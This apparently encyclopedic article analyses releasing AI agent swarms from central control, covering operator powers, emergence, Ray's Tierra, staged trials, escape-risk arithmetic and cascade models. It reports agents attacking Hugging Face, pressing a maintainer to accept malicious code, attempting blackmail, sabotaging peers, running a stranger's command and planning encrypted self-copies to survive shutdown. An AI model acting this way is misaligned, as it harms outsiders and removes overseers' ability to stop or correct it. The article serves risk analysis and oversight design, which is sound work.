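# Releasing a machine swarm from central control: risks, detection of drift, and recovery

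## What releasing a swarm means

Releasing a machine swarm means deliberately giving up some or all central control over a group of autonomous machines while the group keeps running. The machines may be robots, but most recent cases involve AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose their actions. The operator is the person or organisation that starts the swarm and is responsible for it. Central control is the operator's power to set the machines' goals, approve their actions, watch them and stop them. Some operators release a swarm to learn what it does when nobody directs it. Others may do so because the agents make decisions faster than staff can check them.

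### How an agent works

An agent is a program or robot that chooses and carries out its own actions over many steps. A program that reads a mailbox, finds an unpaid invoice, looks up the supplier and drafts a reply is clearly an agent, while one that answers a single question and then waits for the next barely qualifies.

The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* by van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) divides a present-day AI agent into a large language model and a harness. The model has learned from an enormous body of text how to continue a piece of text, and it keeps nothing between calls. The harness is ordinary code that assembles the model's input text, carries out the actions specified in the model's output, and saves whatever has to last. It carries out these actions through tools, which are functions such as searching the web, running code, editing a file or sending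 a message.

In OpenClaw, an open-source framework for agents of this kind, the part of an agent that lasts is a handful of plain text files. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) lists one file with information about the user, another with notes on the local tools, and a short checklist for background work. The harness copies them into the model's input on every turn. *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution* (2026) points out that the agent can also edit these files while it works, so it can change the text that will shape its later behaviour. The same paper dates mainstream adoption of such long-running personal agents to early 2026.

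With these parts alone, an agent would act only when somebody wrote to it. A timer lets it act without a message. According to OpenClaw's documentation, the timer wakes an agent every 30 minutes by default (every hour with some kinds of account), and a setting of zero turns it off. On each waking, the harness sends the model the agent's files and a standing instruction to follow the checklist. If the model requests a tool, for example to read the inbox, the harness runs it, adds the result to the text and calls the model again. This repeats until the model returns a final answer or reports that nothing needs attention. If the checklist file is empty, the harness skips the waking, but if somebody has deleted the file, the agent still wakes and the model decides what to do, which could surprise an operator.

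*OpenLife* (Masumori, Doi and colleagues, 2026) reports on six agents of this general design that ran on the open internet for about twelve weeks. According to the logs of one agent, which later took the name sami, a self without memory wakes each time, reads its predecessor's diary and reconstructs "me" again. The agent then rewrote its persona file around a greeting to the next self that would wake up. Whatever one makes of the greeting, the continuity of such an agent does lie in its files.

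### From one agent to a swarm

A swarm is a group of agents that act at the same time and affect one another, and no single agent is designed to direct all the others. Running one agent many times does not make a swarm. If fifty copies of an agent answer separate questions and none receives what the others write, removing one copy does not affect the other forty-nine.

Suppose the fifty copies also have a shared store, meaning any place that several agents can read and write, such as a folder or a forum. Copy 12 writes a wrong date there, copy 13 plans around it, and copy 30 cites copy 13. Because a model works from the text it is given, an agent that writes to the store changes the input of every agent that reads from it.

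This lowers the value of testing agents one at a time. An operator running separate copies can test one agent often enough to learn its error rate and then multiply by the number of copies, but this doesn't work for a swarm. In an essay for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Vincent Boulanin, Alexander Blanchard and Diego Lopes da Silva argue that agents that each behave as intended may still produce unwanted behaviour when they interact at scale, and that the laboratories' safety work mostly concerns individual models and agents. They argue this rather than measure it, but a simulation of birds from the 1980s shows why the argument is sound.

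### Emergent behaviour in a flock

Emergent behaviour is a pattern in the group that nobody instructed any agent to produce and that arises from the agents' interaction. Reynolds (1987), in *Flocks, Herds, and Schools*, wanted to animate a flock without scripting the path of every bird. He gave each simulated bird, or "boid", three rules, in falling order of priority:

1. Avoid colliding with nearby boids.
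2. Try to match the speed and heading of nearby boids.
3. Try to stay close to nearby boids.

At each step, every rule produces a desired acceleration. The program adds these up in order of priority until the total reaches a boid's maximum acceleration, so a boid about to hit its neighbour swerves first and rejoins the others later. Close neighbours count for more than distant ones. When Reynolds released boids near one another, they began to flock, and soon they were all heading in roughly the same direction at roughly the same speed and turning together. Small flocks merged, and large ones split to pass an obstacle.

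None of the three rules mentions a flock. Reynolds did name the third one "flock centering", but he explains that the centre in question is only the centre of the boids nearby. If a boid sits at position x and its n neighbours at x₁ to xₙ, then, leaving out the weights for distance, the rule pulls it along the vector

(x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ)/n − x.

A boid deep inside the group has neighbours on every side, so their average position is close to its own and the pull is almost zero. At the edge, all the neighbours lie on one side, and the same formula turns the boid inwards. The group therefore holds together at its edge, though no boid has any information about where the edge is. The simulation worked because each boid's view was limited. In an earlier version, every boid aimed for the centre of the whole flock, and widely scattered boids all converged on one point at once, which looked nothing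 like a flock.

Reynolds wrote every rule in the program himself, and it was deterministic, so the same starting positions always gave the same flight. Even so, he could not tell in advance how a run would go. He reports "many unexpected, pleasant surprises", which became annoyances as deadlines approached. He also found that a flock alone in empty space settled into a steady and rather sterile motion, and that the interesting behaviour came from meeting obstacles. Anyone planning a release therefore has reason to distrust a quiet trial in an empty environment.

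Robot swarms use the same principle. Each robot senses its surroundings and nearest neighbours and follows a short program, and a formation or a division of labour emerges from their interactions. The designer writes the rules for one robot and then has to run or simulate the group to find out what those rules produce.

The behavior of agents with language models is harder to interpret than that of boids, because the same input can produce different outputs and the models have learned from human writing. If fifty agents hold an election, it may have arisen from their interactions, or each agent may be repeating what it learned from descriptions of elections. Van Duijn and colleagues warn that these two causes are hard to tell apart. The SIPRI essay blurs them when it lists, among its examples of emergence, a stress test in which Anthropic's model Claude attempted blackmail, since that behavior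 does not require a group of agents. The difference matters to an operator because changing which agents can read one another's messages may break up a pattern that comes from interaction, but it will not change a habit from training.

### Four powers that an operator can give up separately

Suppose a museum runs 50 agents that write and correct entries in its online catalogue and leave notes for one another in a shared folder. Under full central control, the museum has four powers, and it can give up any one and keep the other three.

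| Power | While the museum holds it | After the museum gives it up |
|---|---|---|
| Setting goals | Staff assign each agent its entries every morning | The agents choose what to work on |
| Approving actions | An editor reads every change before it goes online | The agents publish directly |
| Watching | Staff read the shared folder and a log of every action | Staff see only the changes that reach the catalogue |
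| Stopping | One switch shuts down all 50 agents | The agents run on other museums' machines, and the museum has no switch |

The operator can hold or give up each of the four powers, which makes sixteen possible arrangements, and fifteen of them release something. The real number is far larger because the operator can also give up part of a power. The editor might approve only deletions. Staff might read one log in ten, or free five agents and keep directing the other 45. Release is therefore a matter of degree, and a proposal to "release the swarm" is incomplete unless it states which powers the operator will give up, over which agents and for how long.

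One of these powers can also depend on another or partly replace it. A museum that keeps the switch but reads no logs can stop the swarm but has little way of knowing when it should. An editor who must approve every change to the catalogue can partly make up for not having the switch. She can keep the catalogue as it is by approving nothing, although the agents go on running, writing to one another and spending money.

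Reynolds had partial control even over the flock. He could give all the boids a common target to fly towards and move that target around, but the three rules determined each boid's course.

In a real case, Masumori and colleagues assigned six AI agents no tasks and left their daily behaviour undirected, but recorded the logs, metered the budgets and kept the ability to halt any agent. They nominally gave up both setting goals and approving actions, but they gave up control over goals only in part. The design treated an exhausted budget as the agent's death. Partway through the run, the team also removed the default instructions that presented each agent as an assistant with no goals of its own, and introduced it instead as artificial life in the real world. Self-initiated activity rose steeply after this change, and the team concedes that it cannot cleanly separate emergence from the effect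 of the new wording. An operator who stops assigning tasks still influences goals through any standing text left in the agents' files.

AI laboratories have begun to hand parts of these powers to software. The SIPRI essay describes live monitoring, checks in which a second model evaluates an agent's intended action before the agent carries it out, and "circuit breakers" that call in a human when the agents cross some threshold. Such delegation need not amount to release, but the operator keeps these powers in practice only if a person can overrule the software in time.

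### Release, accident and attack

Releasing a swarm is a decision by its operator, who chooses which powers to give up and when. The operator can rehearse the release first in a closed world, a simulated environment such as Emergence World whose events cannot affect people or systems outside it. In the open world, meaning the real internet, economy or physical surroundings, the swarm's actions affect people who had no part in the decision.

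Operators can lose the same powers without deciding to give them up, as OpenAI did in July 2026 when its agents organised among themselves although nobody had released them. Accidents caused by interacting programs also predate language models. In the flash crash of 2010, firms had chosen to run their own high-speed trading algorithms, but escalating interactions between the algorithms, which no firm had chosen, contributed to a 15-minute fall in the United States stock market. The fall cost about $1 trillion, according to the SIPRI essay.

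An attack differs again, because someone outside the swarm controls the agent. An outsider may be able to do this by getting text in front of it. One of the six agents that Masumori and colleagues ran, liv, accepted an access key from an unsolicited email and ran a command with it before checking the sender. The team judged that no catastrophe followed. But the partial release had made this possible, because no human had to approve the command. Giving up approval exposes a swarm to attack even if the operator trusts every agent in it.

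### Three worries

The case for caution is that the operator may lose the power to stop the swarm, the swarm may use resources unpredictably, and its behaviour may drift without anyone noticing.

An operator who intends to give up only the setting of goals may later find that they can no longer stop the swarm either. If an agent's continuity lies in its files, shutting down its program may not be enough, because a copy of those files on another machine can start it again. The agents in OpenLife took a step towards this themselves, with a scheme for moving an encrypted copy of an agent whose host machine the group had agreed was dead. Masumori and colleagues saw no attempt to bypass containment, but they add that their deployment was too contained for this to count as a safety guarantee.

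Agents use resources even when they do no work. Early in the same project, a five-minute timer used most of one agent's daily budget, largely by waking it when it had nothing to do. Fifty agents on OpenClaw's default half-hour timer would wake 2,400 times a day. OpenClaw's documentation gives an estimate of about 100,000 tokens (the word fragments in which providers measure and bill text) for a waking that resends the full conversation history, or 240 million tokens a day for the fifty agents. Starting each waking with a fresh session cuts this to between 5 and 12 million. An operator can calculate these totals in advance, but nobody can calculate how much work the agents will create for one another. Masumori and colleagues found that messages between agents could form self-reinforcing loops.

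Drift is a lasting change in what the swarm does or pursues, away from how it behaved at its release. Emergent behaviour need not involve drift, as with a flock that flies the same way from the first minute to the last. Drift also doesn't require interaction, since fifty agents that never interact can all drift together if their provider replaces the model. Drift is hard to notice because each step can be small. Suppose the museum's agents learn from notes in their folder that longer entries get fewer corrections, and the entries grow by a sentence a month. An editor who compares each entry with last month's version will approve every one. To see the change, she would need saved entries from the week of the release.

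## Deciding whether to release it

The first decision is whether a release would answer a question that a supervised run could not. If the museum wants to know whether its 50 agents would divide the catalogue among themselves when nobody assigns them entries, it only has to stop setting their goals. An editor can still approve every change, and the museum can still switch the agents off. If it wants to know how readers and other museums' agents respond to entries that no editor has seen, it must also publish some entries without approval. A simulation can't replace this test because it contains only the responses that somebody built into it.

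Staff can study almost any question about a released swarm while keeping the power to stop it. An unused stop switch should barely affect the run, so they learn about as much with it as without it. They may be tempted to press it too early, just as something interesting begins, but they can guard against this by writing down the conditions for pressing it in advance.

### The case for release

People who favour release argue that intervening destroys what the operator wants to observe. Thomas Ray, a biologist who hoped to evolve software instead of writing it, makes this argument in *A Proposal to Create a Network-Wide Biodiversity Reserve for Digital Organisms* (1995). He imagines biologists who land on a planet just before complex life appears there, carrying a list of useful organisms such as rice and pigs. He argues that they could not steer single-celled life towards any of these, and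 that trying would probably hold back the diversity they had come for. Someone who knows only algae cannot picture corn, so they could not choose it as a goal. In the museum's case, an editor who corrects every odd note in the shared folder on day three will never learn what those notes would have led to by day thirty.

The other argument concerns timing. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) concludes that people will discover what makes agents interact well either "deliberately and early" or by default in commercial use, after interactions among agents far outnumber those among people. Anthropic prefers the first.

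That is an argument for early study, which can be done without giving up control. Anthropic, for example, used virtual machines for an experiment inspired by behaviour in real deployments. The team told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without mentioning the other two. The agents quickly assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose and began to sabotage one another. Anthropic ran 120 four-hour episodes for each model. With its model Mythos 5, 98% of episodes ended in a truce, while with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, most ended by force or never settled.

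### Ray's reserve for digital organisms

Ray planned an unsupervised population of programs on a computer network, argued publicly that it was safe, and then ran it. In *Artificial life*, Levy (1992) describes his riskier first plan, from 1989. Ray meant to let self-copying programs compete for space in the memory of an ordinary personal computer, isolated from other machines, with metal bars over its disk drive and serial port. Levy points out that carelessness or sabotage could still have carried the programs to a shared computer and on to the network. There, natural selection would have favoured the programs that were hardest to eradicate, much as DDT favoured resistant insects. To prevent this, Christopher Langton and Doyne Farmer, two researchers at Los Alamos, suggested simulating a computer inside the real one and giving it an instruction language that worked nowhere else.

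Ray built this imaginary computer and called it Tierra. In January 1990 he put in a single program, 80 instructions long, that did nothing but copy itself. It was the only one of these programs he wrote, and the later ones evolved from it. Slightly shorter mutants overtook it, and then a 45-instruction program began to spread. This program was too short to copy itself alone, so it used the copying code of its larger neighbours. Hosts evolved that could hide from this parasite, and new parasites evolved that could find them again.

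On one machine, though, a tiny program that copies itself quickly will beat any elaborate one. Ray wanted a larger and more varied environment, and he estimated that a single computer complex enough to provide it would cost $300 million, according to the California Academy of Sciences. His 1995 proposal instead asked the owners of thousands of networked computers to donate spare processing time. Each computer would run Tierra in the background, and the organisms would travel between machines. Because owners mostly use their computers by day, Ray thought the organisms might evolve to migrate around the planet to stay on its dark side. He hoped for a digital version of the Cambrian explosion, when complex animals appeared abruptly. People would then capture useful organisms, breed them, and remove their ability to reproduce before selling them.

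Ray first argued that the organisms were safe because they could run only on Tierra's imaginary computer. On any real machine, they are inert data. Tierra itself does not evolve, and it carries every message between machines. Ray compared it to a mail program. People who write email can't be controlled and are sometimes malicious, he argued, but their messages cause no trouble on the network because they are only data. He also promised hard limits on each organism's traffic. Sun Microsystems hired a security expert, Tsutomu Shimomura, to review the project. The *Network Tierra FAQ* explains that an organism could not reach a machine outside the project, because Tierra replaced any address it requested with the closest participating one. Owners had to install the software themselves and could shut it down at any time.

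Ray gave up setting goals and approving actions, but he could still watch, and every owner had a switch. The review could have been more thorough. According to *A network experiment*, Ray arranged a trial network for Shimomura to experiment with at a workshop, but Shimomura chose not to experiment there.

*Results* (Ray, 1997) describes three tests, each lasting a few days, on about 140 machines in Japan, the United States and Europe. The starting organism had some cells that copied its code and others that gathered data about conditions on other machines. This sensing should have been valuable, because in one test 37% of about 505,000 speed readings were zero, meaning that the Tierra program was asleep on that machine, and any organism that migrated there died. Organisms were also under pressure to keep moving, because *The Apocalypse* (Ray, 1997) describes a periodic killing of every organism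 on a machine.

The organisms kept moving but lost their senses. At first they worked through the list of machines in order, and later they chose destinations at random. Ray's report of the tests mentions no escape. Ray's later account, *Evolution of Complexity*, is more encouraging. It describes organisms whose sensing cells had split into two kinds, giving them three cell types instead of the original two. That was a small step towards a Cambrian explosion, and Ray conceded that nobody could yet measure the potential of digital evolution. *Open-Ended Artificial Evolution* (Standish, 2002) measured the complexity of organisms in a run of Tierra and found no increase.

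Ray's safety argument was sound for Tierra, but it does not apply to AI agents. Outside Tierra, a Tierran organism was only data and could do nothing, whereas an agent's tools act on real computers, and its messages reach people and other agents who may act on them. An email is also only data, but one led the OpenLife agent liv to run a command with a stranger's access key.

The record also gives little support to the claim that group behaviour needs weeks to appear. Tierra's parasites and the arms race that followed took about ten minutes, and Ray reports that the original system always ended in permanent stasis after its rich period. Anthropic's timed runs lasted four and twelve hours. OpenLife ran for about twelve weeks, but its steep rise in self-initiated activity came after the team made a wording change. Some drift could still plausibly take weeks, particularly when agents build on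 notes that accumulate slowly. That is a reason for a long run, but an operator can keep the switch throughout it.

### The case against

Everyone who hosted Tierra had agreed to it, but Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, had not agreed to take part when a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked it in July 2026. Neither had an open-source maintainer whom Anthropic's Mythos 5 pressed to accept malicious code during a test by the UK AI Security Institute. Anderson discusses both cases in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*. Neither was a deliberate release, so they don't show how often a release would go wrong, but they do show that the harm can fall on people who never agreed to take part.

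Supporters of release can reply that commercial agents expose the same outsiders to the same risks, often with nobody studying how the agents behave as a group. A small release that staff watch closely might prevent worse harm to outsiders, but only if the companies that deploy agents learn of the findings in time. This argument also doesn't address consent. Restricting the swarm to sites whose owners have agreed answers much of the objection, though the operator then learns less about how strangers react.

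Another objection to releasing a swarm is that the operator cannot undo some of the effects. A stopped swarm leaves behind files, accounts, posts, running jobs and copies, among other things. The museum can delete its own files, but not the copies that strangers have downloaded or the emails that people have already read. If it waits six months, it can still choose whether to release the swarm, a choice it no longer has after a release. The usual answer is that waiting also does irreversible harm, because companies will meanwhile deploy agents that nobody has studied in groups. This argument holds only if the release changes what those companies do, which it will not if the museum never publishes the results.

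Cleanup may also affect what survives. Ray designed his periodic killings to favour organisms that moved, and Anderson argues that any process that removes swarms will favour those with the most persistent goals. He gives the example of OpenAI clearing the agents' message board without noticing what it was, after which the agents rebuilt it. This is weak evidence of selection, since agents with the same task would have had the same reason to build a board again. Selection in Ray's sense requires copies that vary and pass on their differences. AI agents meet that condition only when they copy files or instructions that shape later agents.

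Finally, later swarms can learn from records of earlier ones. Anderson thinks the Hugging Face incident will almost certainly appear in the training data of future models. He expects one incident to have a small effect, but worries that repeated ones could strengthen the tendency to form swarms from one generation of models to the next. An operator can keep its own logs out of training, but it has little control over what its agents post on the web or what other people write about them.

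This objection is awkward for supporters because their case depends on publishing the findings, and later models may learn the story from what is published. Publishing the conditions and counts while keeping full transcripts off the open web would help somewhat, but it would also make the work harder for others to check.

### Options short of full release

The mildest option is to stop setting goals and keep the other three powers. This is enough to answer most questions about what agents choose to do when left to themselves. It is slow if an editor has to approve everything, so the museum may stop requiring approval for harmless actions such as writing notes in the shared folder.

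A closed world protects outsiders almost completely, if it really is closed. But the museum cannot learn from it how real strangers would respond, and it is hard to know how many clean trials would prove a swarm safe. If the museum cares mainly about how the agents behave towards one another, it may never need to run them outside the closed world.

A trial with only a few agents limits the damage and the cost, but it can miss failures that depend on the number of agents. Anthropic asked swarms of different sizes to build a computer game and counted how many of the agents' proposed code changes made it into the shared program. The fraction fell as the swarms grew from 10 agents to 80, steeply for Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, so a ten-agent trial would have made swarms of these two models look much better. With 80 agents, the two models opened 876 and 980 proposals and closed few of them.

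A fixed end date limits exposure and forces somebody to evaluate the results. Ray's proposal had none. He asked owners for a long-term commitment because nobody knew how long complex software would take to evolve, and if it did evolve, he wanted the reserve to become permanent. Slow progress and success were therefore both reasons to continue. Even with an end date, the operator needs the power to stop the swarm, since somebody has to enforce the date. An end date also doesn't remove residue, and the operator may miss drift that would have appeared a week later.

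These options work best together. The museum could start the agents in a closed world, then let five of them work for two weeks on the sites of two museums that have agreed to take part, with a switch at each site.

### Staged trials of modified organisms

Regulators already have a procedure for releasing organisms that reproduce and spread. Under the European Union's 2001 directive on the deliberate release of genetically modified organisms, developers reduce containment and increase scale step by step, taking each step only if their evaluation of the earlier ones supports it. The World Health Organization's guidance on testing genetically modified mosquitoes, published in 2014 and revised in 2021, applies the same idea in four phases. The table summarises these phases, with a suggested equivalent for swarms.

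| Mosquito trial | What developers must show before the next stage | Equivalent for a swarm |
|---|---|---|
| Laboratory and indoor cages | The modification works, stays stable and creates no unexpected hazard | In a closed world, the group behaves acceptably over repeated runs, and the switch works |
| Outdoor cages or an isolated site | The insects behave as expected in local conditions, and confinement holds | A few agents work only on sites whose owners have agreed, and none reaches beyond them |
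| Open releases of increasing size | The releases reduce mosquitoes or disease without unacceptable side effects | Agents work on the open internet until a fixed date, harm stays below a limit set in advance, and staff can clean up the residue |
| Wide use | Monitoring continues, so there is no final proof of safety | Monitoring continues, and the operator can still withdraw the agents |

Each stage produces a measurement needed for the next. If developers skip the outdoor cage, they have little basis for predicting how the insects will survive and mate in the open, and therefore for choosing the size of the first open site. Under the guidance, developers should also involve the people who live there, which partly answers the objection about outsiders.

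The precedent fits swarms imperfectly because an AI provider can replace the model behind an agent overnight, whereas developers can use the same strain of mosquito at every stage. If the model changes, evidence from earlier stages may no longer apply, and the operator should go back at least one stage.

Staging also depends on a small release staying small. Some modified mosquitoes are self-limiting, so the modification fades from the wild population once releases stop. A gene drive, by contrast, passes itself to more than the usual half of an insect's offspring, so even a small release might spread through a whole population. A swarm that can copy itself to new machines could spread the same way, turning its first open trial into a full release. An operator should therefore remove the ability to copy before the first open stage, as Ray expected companies to do with digital organisms before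 selling them.

### One decision in numbers

Suppose the museum values its finding at $2 million, and a closed run would obtain $1.6 million of that. The release then adds only V = $0.4 million. Suppose also that an escape, meaning that copies keep running where the museum cannot stop them, would cost C = $500 million, mostly to outsiders. All these figures are invented. If p is the probability of an escape, and the closed run carries no such risk, the release is worth more than the closed run when

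V > p × C, or p < V/C = 0.4/500 = 0.0008.

That is 1 in 1,250. The table shows what happens on either side of it.

| Probability of escape | Expected cost of escape | Net gain over a closed run |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | $5 million | −$4.6 million |
| 1 in 1,000 | $0.5 million | −$0.1 million |
| 1 in 10,000 | $0.05 million | +$0.35 million |

Reasonable people could defend any of these three probabilities, and nobody has the evidence to choose between them. There have been few deliberate releases, they used different models and tools, and some escapes might go unnoticed. It would take thousands of clean rehearsals to support a figure as low as 1 in 1,250, and even these would support it only under the conditions rehearsed.

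The result also depends on who calculates it. If the museum counts only the $5 million it would itself have to pay, it will accept any probability below 8%, a hundred times the limit above. This is a good reason to have someone other than the operator approve the release.

The risk also adds up when many operators make the same calculation. Suppose 100 museums each face an independent 1-in-2,000 chance of an escape. Each passes the test, but the chance that at least one swarm escapes is about 5%. The benefits add up more slowly, since the hundredth museum will mostly rediscover what the first one found.

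Even without knowing p, the museum can make release easier to justify by reducing the cost of an escape. If removing the agents' ability to copy themselves and restricting them to consenting sites cut C to $20 million, the limit on p would rise to 2%, or 1 in 50. The museum would still have to defend the assumption that p is below that limit, but this would be far easier than defending a limit of 1 in 1,250.

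### What an approver should require in writing

An approver cannot supply the missing probability, but can refuse to sign until the operator has answered these questions:

1. What will the release tell us that a supervised run or a closed world cannot?
2. Which powers will the operator give up, over which agents, and until what date?
3. Whom outside the organisation could the swarm affect, which of them have agreed, and who will compensate the others?
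4. What did the previous stage show, and did it use the same model, the same tools and a similar number of agents?
5. What probability of escape is the operator assuming, on what evidence, and how high would it have to be to change the decision?
6. What will make staff stop the swarm, who can do it at three in the morning, and when did they last test the switch?
7. What could remain after the swarm stops, and who will look for it?
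8. Who will receive the logs, and how will the operator keep them out of training data?
9. What result would make the operator end the project instead of extending it?

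## Forecasting what the group will do

The museum needs to forecast what its 50 agents will do together before it can answer the approver's questions. Tests of single agents cannot provide that forecast, for reasons that sociologists, epidemiologists and statisticians explained long before language models existed. Their models are simple enough to check by hand.

### Thresholds

In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter studied choices whose benefits and drawbacks depend on how many other people make them, such as joining a riot. A person's threshold is the number of others who must join before that person does.

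In a hypothetical crowd of 100 people, each person has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. The thresholds are 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts rioting unprompted, the person with threshold 1 joins, and the rest follow in turn until all 100 are rioting. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51, but the riot would stop at one person because nobody would join a lone rioter.

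In general, a riot reaches all N people only if, for every number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L people have a threshold of L or less (Macy and Evtushenko, 2020, *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*). The altered crowd fails this condition at L = 1, because only one person has a threshold of 1 or less.

Testing each person alone would miss the difference. Someone alone sees no other rioters, so exactly one person in each crowd riots. The test gives 1% for both crowds, but the groups end at 100% and 1%. Likewise, if a museum agent never deletes entries when its shared folder is empty, staff learn only how it behaves when no other agent has deleted anything. They would need to repeat the test with notes in the folder reporting one deletion, then five, then twenty.

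Real people don't follow their thresholds exactly, so Macy and Evtushenko let each person's chance of joining rise gradually as the number of rioters approached the threshold. A little randomness made the outcome more predictable, because sooner or later somebody joined early and bridged a gap in the thresholds. It also let riots start in groups that had no instigator. Language models vary in their output too, so a gap in the agents' thresholds is poor protection against a cascade in a long run.

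Some evidence suggests that groups of agents can change suddenly. In *Human Values Matter*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) simulated a community of 25 agents that had to earn resources to survive and could give to or attack one another. They used prompts to change some agents' values. The community's survival changed abruptly when about 25% of the agents had lost their benevolence, or when about 75% had a heightened desire for power. Zhang and colleagues varied the make-up of the group and did not measure any agent's threshold. They also warn that the percentages depend on the model, and they made resources scarce on purpose, so the museum can't use either number.

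### How a thousand agents came to agree

In August 2026, news reports such as *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To* (Öz, 2026) described agents that reached agreement with no leader and no reward. The study behind these reports, *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia, 2024), gave each agent one of two meaningless labels, k or z, with half the group starting on each. A program then picked one agent at a time, showed it a list of all the other agents and their labels, and asked it to choose which label to support. The agents had no memory of earlier rounds. Because models pick some names more often than others, the program kept swapping the two labels at random.

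Let m be the share of agents supporting k minus the share supporting z. The probability that an agent chose k closely followed the formula

P(m) = ½[tanh(βm) + 1],

where β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. At β = 0 it tosses a coin, and at a very high β it always joins the larger side. Physicists use the same formula for atoms that align in a magnet. It is also the S-shaped curve that Macy and Evtushenko used for a gradual threshold, here with every agent's threshold at half the group.

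As agents update one by one, m moves towards tanh(βm). Suppose k leads by 55 agents to 45, so that m = 0.1. With β = 2, m moves towards tanh(0.2), or about 0.2, so the lead grows towards 60 to 40. With β = 0.5, m moves towards about 0.05 and the lead shrinks. A small lead grows only if β is above 1. Reaching complete agreement within a reasonable time requires a higher β, roughly β > ½ ln N, which is about 2 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000.

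In groups of 50, Claude 3 Opus and GPT-4 Turbo agents reached complete agreement in all 20 runs, while Claude 3 Haiku and GPT-3.5 Turbo agents did not in any. For most models, β fell as the group grew, which limited how large a group could be and still agree. The limit was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had not reached its limit at 1,000 agents, the largest group size in the study.

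These results are less general than the headlines suggest. The models date from 2023 and 2024, and De Marzo and colleagues timed only one run of GPT-4 Turbo with 1,000 agents. De Marzo told Öz that the same law held for every model, but the preprint describes GPT-3.5 Turbo as an exception that tended to go against slight majorities. The task also had no right answer and no consequences.

*Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (2026) repeats the measurement and offers an explanation for the limit. Agents followed a majority of 75% to 25% every time, whatever the group's size. They lost track of the majority only when it was slight and the list was long. If this explanation is right, a museum that posts a running tally in the shared folder could unintentionally remove the limit.

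In this unusually clear-cut case, staff who know β and the size of the group could predict that the agents will agree and roughly how long it will take. They could not predict whether the agents will choose k or z, because the group starts evenly split and chance decides the first few moves.

AlphaGalileo's *Artificial intelligence is more effective at building consensus* mentions a follow-up study by the same team in which groups of individually sound agents agreed on something wrong. Anthropic measured a related failure in groups of four agents that had to choose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts that all four knew favoured the worse option, and the facts showing that the other was better were each known to only one agent. A single agent with all the facts almost always chose correctly, so testing the models alone would have led to nearly perfect decisions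 being expected from the groups. Groups running Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups running the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance.

### How an idea spreads

Epidemiologists forecast an outbreak from the average number of people each patient infects. The equivalent for a message is

R = readers per message × chance that a reader adopts it and passes it on.

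Suppose each message has 20 readers. If 4% of them adopt the idea in it, R = 0.8, and the idea dies out after an average of five messages, including the original. If 6% adopt it, R = 1.2, and each round produces 20% more messages than the last. Starting from one message, the twentieth round produces about 38, provided the agents haven't run out of new readers.

Tests of single agents can hardly distinguish these two cases. In 100 test readings, staff would see about four adoptions in one case and six in the other, a difference that could easily be due to chance. To measure a rate of 5% to within one percentage point, they would need about 1,800 readings.

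Even when R is 1.2, with 20 readers who each have a 6% chance of adopting a message, the probability that the message eventually dies out is about 67%, because the first few readers may all ignore it. If a museum planted such a message in three separate trials, there is about a 30% chance that it would die out in all three.

In the museum's folder, all 49 other agents can read each note, so R exceeds 1 if the adoption rate is above 1 in 49, or about 2%. The rate may also rise as more agents adopt the idea, since agents tend to follow majorities.

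Anderson describes a July 2026 case in which an OpenAI agent justified continuing an attack by pointing out that its peers were doing it. He adds that agents probably found the swarm's message board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat, so they may have been unusually receptive. An estimate of R based on them would probably be too high for ordinary agents. Anderson also cites experiments by Papadopoulos and colleagues in which it was easy to stop bad ideas from spreading between agents, though that may change.

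### Three agents and a decaying store

An idea can also survive in a shared store after every agent has forgotten it. Jones and Hauert (2026), in *Emergent Culture in Minimal LLM Systems*, gave three agents a shared text store and a way to send messages, but no memory from one cycle to the next. Each agent could write at most 5,000 characters per cycle. Letters and digits in the store became garbled with age, and the program deleted an item after about 16 cycles. The agents' instructions were to be curious and creative, to explore and play, and to continue their work.

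In each of ten runs of 100 cycles, the agents kept themes going for much longer than 16 cycles. They reread old text, summarised it and wrote it out again, which restarted the decay. Some invented names lasted almost the whole run. In terms of R, a name survives if each copy leads on average to at least one new copy before it decays.

How the agents used the store varied between runs:

- In four runs, they kept adding to a few large files. Between 38% and 52% of the stored text they read was garbled, but they reread nearly everything.
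- In four others, they wrote new files each cycle, with the cycle's number in the file name, and read them in the next cycle.
- In the remaining two, they created 824 and 1,690 files with descriptive names and often never opened them. The list of names itself served as their memory.

Jones and Hauert used two combinations of models, and each produced all three patterns, so knowing the models and the prompt was not enough to predict which pattern a run would follow. In every run, however, the agents came to put cycle numbers in their file names, probably because their instructions included the cycle number.

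Jones and Hauert looked for words that appeared in only one run, to separate what a group had invented from habits the models had learned in training. This is a sensible check, but ten runs is a small sample. They also ran no version without decay, so they can't say whether decay caused the agents to maintain their themes. The behaviour depended partly on the instruction to explore and play, since agents without it tended to conclude that they had nothing to do.

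### Failing together

Agents can fail together without exchanging a single message. Suppose that each of n agents makes a mistake with probability p. The average number of mistakes is np, and the variance is

n·p(1 − p)·[1 + (n − 1)ρ],

where ρ is the correlation between any two agents' mistakes. It is 0 if they are independent and 1 if the agents always fail together.

A group of 100 agents with a 2% error rate averages two mistakes per round. If the agents err independently, the standard deviation is 1.4, so a round with more than five mistakes is rare. If the correlation between any two agents' errors is ρ = 0.3, the average is still two, but the standard deviation rises to about 7.8.

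One way to get a correlation of 0.3 is for all 100 agents to make the same decision in 30% of rounds and decide independently in the rest. If each agent errs 2% of the time, all 100 fail together in 0.3 × 0.02 = 0.6% of rounds, or about once in 167. With fully independent agents, ten or more mistakes would occur in the same round only about once in 29,000 rounds. An editor who can fix five mistakes a day would cope easily with the independent agents, but the correlated agents would one day leave her with 100 mistakes to fix.

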